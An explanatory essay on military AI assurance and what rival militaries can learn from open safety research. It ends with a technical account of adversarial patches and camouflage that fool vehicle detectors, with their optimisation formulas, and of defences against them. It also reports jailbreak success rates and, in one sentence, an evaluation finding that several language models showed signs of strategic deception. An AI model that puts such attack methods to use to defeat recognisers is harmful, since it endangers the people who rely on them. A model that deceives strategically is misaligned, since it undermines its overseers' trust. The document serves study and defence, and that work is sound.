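# Open AI Safety Research and What Rival Militaries Learn From It

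## What military AI assurance is and how it can reach a rival

Armed forces use machine learning to sort images, find targets and advise commanders. Military AI assurance is the evidence and argument that justify trusting such a system to behave as intended in the conditions where it will be used. Much of the science behind it is civilian and public. Universities, companies and standards bodies publish methods for finding and repairing weaknesses in learned models, and an engineer working for China's armed forces can read them as easily as one working for the US Air Force. Opinions differ on what this means for governments that might deliberately share assurance knowledge with a rival. The open literature may already have made such sharing pointless, less risky or more valuable, or it may itself be a leak.

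### The truck and the bus

Suppose an air force has bought a drone with an image recogniser, a program that labels each vehicle in the drone's video. Crews will use the labels when they choose what to strike, so the air force wants to know whether it can trust the recogniser to tell a military truck from a bus.

The developers showed a model many labelled pictures and corrected its wrong outputs until it had learned its own procedure for recognising a truck, rather than writing a rule for what a truck looks like. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, explains why this makes testing hard. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no plain interpretation in terms of the input picture and the output label. A small change in the input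 can change the label. The output also depends in complicated ways on the training pictures, so a good result in one test may not generalise to the next.

Test and evaluation is the armed forces' process for measuring whether a system works and is fit to field. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing and evaluation from the decision to field. Testing produces data, as when the air force flies the drone over roads where it already knows what each vehicle is and counts the right and wrong labels. Evaluation judges those counts against a stated criterion. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system, weighing that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. The paper is about AI agents that support commanders, but its vocabulary fits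 the drone equally well.

The counts need careful reading. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. Precision is the share of vehicles labelled "truck" that really are trucks, and recall is the share of real trucks that the recogniser finds. Suppose the drone films 50 trucks and 950 buses, and the recogniser labels 60 vehicles as trucks, 40 of them rightly and 20 wrongly. Then:

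- accuracy = (40 + 930) / 1,000 = 97%
- precision = 40 / 60 = 67%
- recall = 40 / 50 = 80%

An officer who heard only the first figure would trust the recogniser far too much, because one in three of the objects it labels as trucks is a bus.

An assurance case connects such figures to the decision. Richard and colleagues describe it as claims about what must hold for the system to be acceptable, evidence bearing on those claims, and an argument for why evidence gathered in a test supports a claim about the system in service. The argument is easy to neglect, but without a good one, a sound test can lead to a wrong conclusion. If the same recogniser, with the same error rates, is moved to a road where only 5 vehicles in 1,000 are trucks, it will find 4 of them and mislabel about 21 buses as trucks. Its precision drops from 67% to 16% although the software has not changed. Richard and colleagues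 find that this argument is the weak point in current practice for AI agents.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when inputs are unusual, degraded or chosen by an opponent. Military recognition systems have often lacked it. Defense One's report of a 2021 test, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, described an experimental program that did well in perfect conditions but performed badly after a subtle change. It was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. Bloomberg published these Pentagon figures for Maven in 2024, and Air Force Times cited them again in 2026, so the current system may do better.

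Opponents deliberately degrade a model's inputs. Russian forces in Ukraine have painted military trucks with zebra stripes. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the University of Texas's Radionavigation Laboratory, explains that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may fail to recognise them. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reports that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly, presumably because the other side can photograph the stripes and retrain its model. The stripes resemble a crude adversarial example, which is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it.

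### Five kinds of knowledge

A rival air force has the same problem with its own drones. Five kinds of knowledge could help it, and they differ in how easily they cross borders and how much the recipient has to supply itself.

The general principles of AI assurance are simple enough to state in a sentence. For example, testers should try an image recogniser on pictures its developer has never seen, and they should not treat a model's own confidence as evidence that it is right. No government could keep such ideas secret, and competent engineers are likely to work them out on their own.

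Published methods are procedures that a reader can repeat, such as an algorithm that finds the smallest change to a picture that makes a recogniser label a truck as a bus, or a way of training the recogniser on altered pictures so that such changes no longer fool it. A paper gives the steps and often the code, but the reader still needs engineers who can adapt them, computing power, and pictures of the vehicles that matter to its own forces. Methods can also serve purposes their inventors did not intend. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the US policy research organisation RAND, gives the example of a test that measures how well a model can assist cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train that ability. Similarly, a tester can use the picture-altering algorithm to find a recogniser's weak points, and an enemy can use it to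 design paint that fools the recogniser.

Software tools take less skill to use than a paper because they already implement the method. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) discuss two civilian examples in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*: Inspect, a framework for testing AI models from the UK AI Safety Institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. They judge that working with a rival on such frameworks probably exposes no sensitive details of national infrastructure. General research software is slightly riskier because it could also speed up work on more capable systems, though so much already exists that another package may add little.

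Process standards set out who tests what, when, and with how much independence. Under the Pentagon's manual, for example, developers train the model on one set of pictures, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The testers withhold a fourth set from the developers. It shares no pictures with the other three and must include examples unlike the training data, so that a recogniser cannot pass merely because its developers fitted it to the test. Any foreign air force can copy this arrangement, because the Pentagon cleared the manual for public release, along with its AI guidebook and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), another public document on defence, explains how to prepare an assurance case,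 establish it, and maintain it while the system is in operation. Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols among the easier subjects for rivals to work on together, since writing them down mostly codifies what all parties know. A military that copies these documents still needs a test office with the standing to fail a programme that its superiors want.

Data about a particular system includes the pictures of trucks and buses, the trained model and the record of when it fails. Keeping this data secret has a clear military purpose, because a rival could use a list of the conditions in which the recogniser mistakes trucks for buses to disguise its own trucks. The rival would learn much less from the list about how far to trust its own recogniser, which is a different model trained on different pictures. Maven's history illustrates how closely such knowledge is guarded, and that some of it still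 leaks. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests and that its budget is classified. Through hundreds of interviews, Manson still found out that its early detections were wrong more than half the time. Some data is hard to obtain even without secrecy rules. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on 500,000 hours of wartime video, and no published method is a substitute for such footage.

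### The open channels

An open channel is any route by which knowledge reaches a rival without an agreement or theft. Deliberate sharing is when one government knowingly gives another safety or assurance knowledge.

Research papers are the most familiar channel. Many are free online, and some have both US and Chinese authors. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers from these two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair. At conferences, a visitor can ask why an experiment failed before it worked. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, so a rival's engineers can attack, test and retrain it on their own machines. They can also get testing software that has been publicly released. Engineers from rival countries sit together on the committees of civil standards bodies, which write common rules for AI products. Armed forces also share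 knowledge when they publish manuals.

These routes carry principles, methods, tools and process standards. The failure record of a particular weapon seldom gets into them.

### Why a rival's reliable weapons might be welcome, or unwelcome

If the rival's drone mistakes a bus for a truck near a disputed border and kills the passengers, the other side may believe the strike was deliberate and retaliate. RAND counts crises caused by failures of autonomous military systems among the risks that may require international cooperation. In Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that accidents with military AI are in nobody's interest. They say the United States could influence how armed forces around the world adopt the technology by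 sharing good assurance practice. Their proposals for China itself are narrower and begin with keeping decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands.

The obvious objection to helping a rival is that a recogniser good at sparing buses is also good at finding military trucks, which in a war would belong to the country that had helped. RAND raises another objection, that giving a rival "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage it to put its AI to more dangerous uses because it trusts the AI more. American officials once withheld locks for nuclear weapons from Pakistan because of a similar fear.

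Whether this second objection holds depends on how many more flights commanders order once they have greater confidence in the system, which an outsider can hardly know in advance. The expected number of mistaken strikes is the error rate per flight multiplied by the number of flights. If better engineering halves the error rate and the rival then flies three times as often, mistakes rise by half. If it flies less than twice as often, they fall.

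The objection is also stronger against training methods that improve the recogniser, which give commanders a reason to use it, than against honest testing, which may give them a reason not to. The 2021 trial would have given that reason to anyone tempted to believe the program's 90% confidence. So a state that fears a rival's overconfidence has more reason to want the rival to have good tests than good models, although a test that finds faults also shows engineers what to fix.

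One reply to these worries is that Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of the same techniques. RAND accepts that there is truth in this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

### Availability, uptake and effect

Published research can affect a rival military in three stages, which are availability, uptake and effect. Arguments about what rivals learn often take evidence of one stage as proof of a later one. If a paper on fooling vehicle recognisers appears online, it is available, which means only that the rival could read it. Uptake happens when people in the rival's armed forces read it, or when engineers at a laboratory that serves them repeat the experiment. Effect happens when practice changes as a result, for example when the air force adds the attack to its acceptance test and rejects a recogniser it would otherwise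 have bought.

The process can fail at any step. Engineers may overlook the paper among thousands of others, or a laboratory may reproduce the attack and publish on it without speaking to the people who run the acceptance tests. The tests may also change for reasons unrelated to the paper. To show that the paper had an effect, one has to know what the air force would have done without it, and its own researchers might have found the same attack a few months later.

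Availability, uptake and effect each require different evidence. A public document is enough to prove availability. Citations, author affiliations, training courses and procurement notices can be signs of uptake, though a citation by a university author proves only that the author knew the work, not that any test squadron did. Effect would show in test records, revised procedures that name their source, or testimony from the people who made the decisions, but armed forces release little of this. Even in the United States, an outsider can read the rule that testers must withhold a set of pictures from the developer but cannot readily check whether they follow it. Evidence about the flow between China and the United States should therefore be counted only toward the step it establishes, and even a large citation count is evidence of uptake at most.

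## Four views of what open research means for official sharing

The United States and China have begun official talks in which they could share assurance knowledge. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Sheehan, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). In September the two sides proposed a system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). None of these topics is specifically military, but an air force buying an image recogniser for its drones also has to assess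 a model before deployment.

Anyone deciding what to share in such talks has to consider how much the rival can already read. There are four main views:

- The redundant view is that open channels already carry what matters, so deliberate sharing adds little.
- The safer view is that officials can share what is already public at little extra risk, so openness gives them a safe place to start.
- The more significant view is that what matters most is unpublished, or comes only with practice, so deliberate sharing would add a great deal.
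- The leak view is that the open flow itself strengthens the rival's forces, and that governments should narrow it.

Nobody appears to have defended any of these four views in full for military AI. Most of the relevant work is about civilian models, and some of the best arguments for a view come from people who do not hold it.

### The redundant view

The redundant view has no declared advocate. The arguments for it are remarks that people made in support of other conclusions.

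This view begins with the claim that most of the knowledge needed to build a trustworthy recogniser is already public. Bucknall and colleagues offer some support for this, since they think protocols mostly codify shared knowledge. They also report that since 2017 American researchers in AI safety have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country. But most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors.

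The rival must also be able to use what it reads, and China probably can. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 large language models in seven areas of serious risk. The lab found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would deceive strategically, which was similar to what leading American developers had found. People who can run such an evaluation may need little official instruction in testing.

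A rival may independently discover a method that is still unpublished, as RAND conceded in a January 2025 commentary. Officially sharing the method then saves the rival only the time it would have spent discovering it. Suppose the Chinese air force would have worked out a better acceptance test in six months. Sharing the test today would prevent, at most, six months' worth of mistaken strikes. RAND replies that a lead of months could matter, and gives this as a reason to withhold technical insights. But if six months can matter in a competition, they can also matter for safety, which counts against calling the insights redundant.

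The only thing left to share would be data about particular systems, which no government is likely to hand to a rival.

Experience with civilian models casts doubt on the assumption that developers who can read safety research will apply it. Researchers have published many defences against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safety controls. Yet standard jailbreaks drew harmful responses from R1-0528, a 2025 model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems, according to Knight and Singer. Access to the same public research had evidently not led to equal safeguards, but the figures do not show why. If DeepSeek's engineers did not know how to do better, official advice might have helped. If the company had other priorities, advice would have changed little, and official sharing would be redundant for that reason rather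 than because the research was already public. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, expects each country's own decisions to affect safety more than any agreement between the two.

### The safer view

People who take the safer view also start from the fact that the rival can read published work. They conclude that officials risk little by discussing it, and they think the discussion has benefits.

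*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) comes close to stating this view. Casper and Mindermann wrote it with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Huawei, Tsinghua University, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who took part as individuals. It says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often benefit every party, at "little to no competitive cost", though elsewhere it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

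The detailed argument comes from Bucknall and colleagues, who ask what a country risks by cooperating with a rival on AI safety research. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It might help the rival to gain on the leader. It might expose secrets about other strategic matters, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. Finally, it might give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rate four areas of research against these risks:

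| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival gain | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

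Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. The parties can restrict the checks to properties that all of them know in advance, but inspectors in a data centre might also learn about its security. A partner who helps build the checking tool could rig it to hide cheating. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing that risk by developing the tool in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

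Protocols are among the areas best suited to cooperation, although states sometimes use standard-setting to advance their own interests. A partner could divert shared infrastructure, such as computers, to harmful work. Evaluations carry a less obvious risk, because testers must draw out a model's best performance to find out whether it is dangerous, and anyone who learns how to do that can also build a better model. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now include that phrase in their models' standing instructions. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit cooperation better than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against any of them.

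The ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and they need adjusting for weapons. Protocols rate so well partly because the parties can leave out anything that touches national security, which two air forces comparing acceptance tests could hardly do. Civilian researchers also worry mostly about making models more capable. Withholding test pictures from developers doesn't make a recogniser more capable, but it helps an air force reject bad recognisers and field good ones. Bucknall and colleagues mention that advances in safety could make a system more suitable for deployment, which is the whole purpose of assurance for a weapon.

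The Singapore document is not independent support for the claim of mutual interest. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for that claim, and several people, including Bucknall and Mindermann, worked on both documents.

RAND is warier of technical subjects, because many safety methods have other uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and it works as well for Communist Party ideology as for values Americans would support. Research into the inner workings of models, meant to help show that they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk-management protocols and incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues agree about protocols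 but would also include technical research on verification.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), offers a military version of the safer view. It suggests that countries could share civilian research on AI safety and publish how their armed forces test AI, without technical details of particular systems. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to conduct them while keeping its own private. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a rival that learns to test well may field more effective military AI. They say a country could limit this risk by publishing only a general account of its process. But an account too general to improve the rival's tests will not help the rival's drones avoid hitting buses, and will at most reassure outsiders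 that testing takes place.

The safer view has a similar difficulty even outside the military. If a document is harmless because the rival already knows its contents, sharing it teaches the rival nothing. One answer is that agreement can be useful even when the information is old. For instance, Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition of an AI incident. The alert system that the two governments proposed in September would need one, because without it a warning from Beijing might mean something different in Washington.

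### The more significant view

On the more significant view, the rival can read the method but lacks experience applying it, and people with that experience would have to pass it on. Guest and Williams (2024) come close to this view in *Topics for track IIs*, a study of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. They note that specialists already agree on many good practices, such as having an outside team attack a powerful model before its release. Participants in the talks could therefore share what they have learned from applying these practices.

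Knight and Singer would have the two countries discuss how to organise red teams (groups that try to defeat a model's safety controls) and set up their experiments, while keeping their specific tactics to themselves. Two air forces could similarly compare how they choose and guard the pictures they withhold from developers, without revealing which pictures fooled their recognisers. Knight and Singer also judge that China lacks America's technical infrastructure for measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. This supports the claim that there is a gap to fill, but a few meetings could not fill it. Knight and Singer say China must invest in its own capacity to make cooperation worthwhile.

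Qi Haotian of Peking University extends the idea to armed forces in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). He suggests that China and the United States might one day share some of their testing and validation practices in a "limited and localized" way. He thinks this would help each side understand the other better and make misjudgment less likely, but he does not argue that it would improve anyone's weapons.

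Sheehan makes a related point about civilian AI. American officials cannot simply believe Chinese counterparts who say they take a risk very seriously, but they can often tell from a dialogue whether the other side has thought the risk through. A published paper is a poor substitute for dialogue because it shows only its authors' understanding of the risk, not the government's.

As a rule of thumb for what to share, Sheehan also suggests that one would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The numbers are illustrative. For weapons, the safety gain would shrink or vanish if the adversary flew more missions because it trusted its drones more.

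Official talks may not be a good way to convey practical knowledge. Knight and Singer think the first US-China government dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, failed because the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls.

Chinese scholars also disagree about how far to go. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua advises the two countries to build on agreed principles in military matters and not to rush into technical cooperation. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published the essays, favours joint discussion of evaluation and safety testing. Xiao's earlier article, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), recommends exchanges on less sensitive subjects such as safety principles and best practices, once both sides have identified the areas where cooperation is impossible. It adds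 that China regards American technology controls as an attempt to contain it. These are academics' opinions, and they are only weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces would be willing to disclose.

The more useful the practical knowledge is, the more it may help the rival fight. Sharing it can also reveal the sharer's weaknesses. Guest and Williams warn that a participant may disclose more than the government intended, and that rivals who learn that a country's AI systems are not robust will know to target them. A tester explaining why a procedure matters may find it hard not to mention the system that failed.

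### The leak view

In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a report on Pentagon-funded research, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that China has "systematically weaponized" the openness of science. The committee says openness in democracies rests on reciprocal trust, whereas Chinese institutions do research at the state's direction and for its purposes, including military ones. Some Pentagon officials maintain that fundamental research, whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, should stay open if it is neither classified nor controlled, but the committee argues that this approach invites exploitation.

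It counts hundreds of Pentagon-supported papers with co-authors from China's defence research and industrial base. A more telling case study cites a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. The document credits the partnership with leading China to new materials and technologies for advanced weapons. Outsiders rarely see such testimony about what a partnership achieved, although an institution praising its own partnership may exaggerate.

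The argument applies to AI assurance only if four further premises hold. The first is that a more reliable weapon is more dangerous in a rival's hands, which Horowitz and Scharre accept as a real possibility. The second is that even a short delay is worth having, which RAND's point about a lead of months helps support. The third is that the United States gives away more than it gets back, and the fourth is that restrictions would work without doing too much harm. The committee asserts the third premise but does not establish it for AI assurance, since its two main case studies concern hypersonic weapons and high-yield explosives.

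The committee's remedies also mainly target collaboration. Its chairman's bill would deny federal science funding to researchers who work with institutions that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a security risk. The bill would not stop an engineer in China from downloading a paper written by Americans alone. Nobody appears to have made the full case that assurance research should be kept out of the open literature because China's armed forces might use it.

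### Which views fit together

The safer and more significant views are compatible if they concern different kinds of knowledge. An American official could think it harmless to go through a public testing manual with Chinese counterparts, and also think they would learn much more from an afternoon with the people who ran the tests. Knight and Singer go further and regard advice on running tests as both valuable and safe to share. Their view depends on whether testers can separate the procedure from what they found by using it.

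The view that open research makes official sharing redundant and the view that it makes sharing more significant can also both be right, if principles are common knowledge and practice is not. They contradict each other only when they address the same question, such as whether a Chinese test squadron could run a particular acceptance test from the published description alone.

The leak view and the redundant view reach different conclusions, but both assume that the rival receives a great deal of open research and uses it. Someone who believes this flow is harmful but unstoppable would share the committee's alarm and still think official sharing would add little. It is also consistent to let officials discuss what is already public while restricting what researchers publish next.

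The committee's case of the professor even somewhat supports the more significant view. The Chinese partners may have learned things from twelve years of joint work that they could not have learned from the professor's papers. Someone who drew that lesson might leave publication alone but restrict joint laboratories and be very cautious about official exchanges between testers.

### The questions of fact

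Much of the disagreement comes down to four factual questions:

- How much useful knowledge reaches the rival? The redundant and leak views both require a large flow, and of methods that matter for weapons rather than AI research in general. The answer may differ between principles, methods, tools, process standards and data.
- Is it enough to change practice? If engineers can build a sound acceptance test from papers and manuals, official sharing has little to add. If they repeatedly fail for want of experience, it could add a lot, provided that their superiors want the test to work.
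- Which way does the knowledge flow? RAND thought in 2025 that the United States clearly led in technical safety but could learn from China's experience with incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations then required in some form. Sheehan thinks that future breakthroughs in testing and safety may just as well come from China. The more that flows towards the United States, the more it would lose if China answered restrictions with its own.
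- Can governments use the flow, or close it? Officials can use it if published work gives them a common starting point for talks. They can close it only if their restrictions cover the knowledge that matters and researchers in other countries do not publish the same results.

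## What published attacks on vision systems teach a rival military

Open research on adversarial examples is a good place to start measuring what rival militaries learn, because there is a lot of it and every air force with an image recogniser shares the weakness it describes. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND report on military uses, says that researchers published thousands of papers on fooling machine-learning models and defending them between 2013 and 2020. A rival's engineers could use these papers to hide trucks from American drones, or to find the faults in their own recogniser before relying on it.

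### How an attacker finds the change

To a computer, a picture is a long list of brightness values. A recogniser turns the list into a score for each label. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the correct label scores badly. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. If x is the picture, y its true label, f the model, L the loss and δ the change, the attacker's problem is:

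maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Some researchers measure size by the biggest change to any single brightness value. Others use the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A simple model might compute its "truck" score as a weighted sum of 10,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker moves each value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each move lowers it by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1. Random moves of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.01. Real models are more complicated, but the attacker can calculate how the loss changes with each brightness value, move the values slightly in the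 direction that raises the loss, and repeat.

That calculation requires the model, which only a white-box attacker has. A black-box attacker has to train a stand-in and hope that whatever fools the stand-in also fools the target. Researchers call this transfer, and it often works. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the missing knowledge matters, using a simple model that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 73% accuracy. A white-box attack cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had different training pictures and guessed the model's design wrongly still cut it to 18%, or to 20% after blurring the stand-in's training pictures to imitate a different camera. The missing knowledge weakened the attack only a little, but this attacker could alter every pixel directly.

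### From pixels to paint

An enemy can edit the pixels in a drone's video only by breaking into the network that carries it. As Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, an intruder there could do far more damage in other ways. Without that access, the enemy has to change the scene, by sticking a printed patch on a truck or covering the whole truck in a pattern.

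The pattern can look as different from ordinary paint as the attacker likes. But it fills only part of the picture, a printer must be able to reproduce its colours, and it has to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet. Researchers deal with the last difficulty by averaging over many pictures and many random alterations. A typical version of the problem is:

minimise E[s(x, t(P))] + λ₁N(P) + λ₂V(P) over P

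P is the pattern, and s is the model's confidence that there is a vehicle in picture x when the vehicle carries the pattern. The random alteration t rotates the pattern, resizes it or changes its brightness, and E is the average over pictures and alterations. N is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and V is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the penalties count.

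An adversarial pattern succeeds much less often when it has to work across many views. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, placed two-metre decals on the roofs of vehicles in simulated aerial pictures. When they designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, every decal stopped the model from marking out the vehicle. A single printable decal, designed to work on any vehicle from a range of heights, succeeded in 42% of the same pictures. The lower figure is more relevant to a real truck, because its paint stays the same from one frame of video to the next.

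### Trials on real vehicles

In one of the first aerial trials, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs in Adelaide and photographed them from a tall building and a drone, at heights of 40 and 60 metres. In the examples shown in their paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, the detector's confidence that a car was present fell from above 0.9 to between 0.3 and 0.4. This was encouraging for attackers, but the researchers had complete knowledge of the detector and had optimised the patches on hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park.

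Hartnett and colleagues ran a harder test, driving a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). A large patch inserted digitally into test pictures reduced a car detector's average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.45 to zero. A random patch of the same size reduced it only to 0.27. But when they printed patches four feet square and fixed them to the Jeep, they found no frame of video in which a patch worked as intended. They suspected that scale was the cause, because in one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

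The trial was modest. Each model took at most eight hours to train, and the researchers tried few kinds of patch. Their RAND report with Zhang gives a slightly better result for the attacker. At a height of about 100 feet, the patches made the models misidentify the Jeep as two objects, but above that the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

Chinese researchers have concentrated on camouflage that covers a whole vehicle. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), from Beihang University in Beijing, describes a method for drawing a model's attention away from the vehicle with a pattern inconspicuous to people. The paper leaves testing on a real vehicle to future work. Later researchers mostly used miniatures, such as the 1:24 scale cars in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) and the 18-centimetre printed car in *In-the-Wild Camouflage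 Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026).

In October 2026, *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial of camouflage on a full-size Audi. The team, from Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus and Zhejiang University, attacked self-driving models that combine the views of six cameras into a map of the surroundings. They designed the camouflage in a driving simulator, printed it and stuck it to the car, then collected 150 samples from different angles and distances. They repeated the sampling with the car in normal paint and in an older camouflage of their own.

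The new camouflage hid the car in 50% of the cases where the model it was designed for had detected the car in its normal paint. The average on three other models was 51%, so the attackers did just as well without access to these models. Their older camouflage, designed for single-camera detectors, managed between 29% and 43%. Nobody tested an unoptimised busy pattern, so it is unclear how much of the effect any loud paint job would have had. The cameras were also at street level, so the results are weak evidence of how well the camouflage would work against a drone.

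In their aerial study, Shrestha and colleagues compared their optimised decal with an ordinary one of the same size. On four object detectors, the ordinary decal accounted for between half and nine tenths of the optimised one's apparent success. Success also depended on the camera's height and angle. Against a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle, the optimised decal succeeded in 69% of simulated pictures taken from nearly overhead at 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Averaged over all heights, its success rate was 29% when the camera pointed almost straight down and zero when it was tilted more than 60 degrees.

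They then photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances scaled to match a real flight. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, but it might still work occasionally. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, and even a decal with a true rate of 13.3% would fail 21 times in a row about one time in twenty, if the trials were independent.

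Digital tests can also mislead attackers about which design is best. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that strips placed on the ground around a car reduced a detector's confidence by 86% in edited pictures, against 73% for a roof patch. In outdoor results from a side street, which Woo and Lee credit to Du and colleagues, roof patches worked better, reducing confidence by 66% to 80%, against 25% to 57% for ground strips. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

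### Two published defences

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) is the standard reference for treating it as a min-max problem:

minimise E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner part is the attacker's problem described above. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss as low as possible when the attacker has raised it as far as it can. In practice, the computer alters each batch of training pictures to attack the model, updates the model on the altered pictures, and then attacks the updated model. This takes much more computing than ordinary training, and it prepares the model only for the kinds of change the inner attacker is allowed to make.

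Lyu and colleagues tried a simpler version. In simulation, their camouflage had reduced the main model's average precision from 0.618 to 0.191. After they retrained the model on 500 pictures of camouflaged cars, it scored 0.615. A smaller model recovered only from 0.285 to 0.479, below the 0.721 it had scored on normal paint. They kept the camouflage fixed during retraining, but a real opponent could design a new pattern against the improved model. Some of the gain may also have come from extra training on simulated pictures, because one of the models scored higher on the camouflaged car after retraining than it had on the normal one before.

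Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight version of it. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and runs the recogniser on all of them. The label that comes up most often is the answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If pA is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and pB is the share that get the runner-up, then no change smaller than R, measured by the ℓ₂ norm, can alter the answer:

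R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the recogniser labels 90% of the noisy copies "truck" and 10% "bus". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

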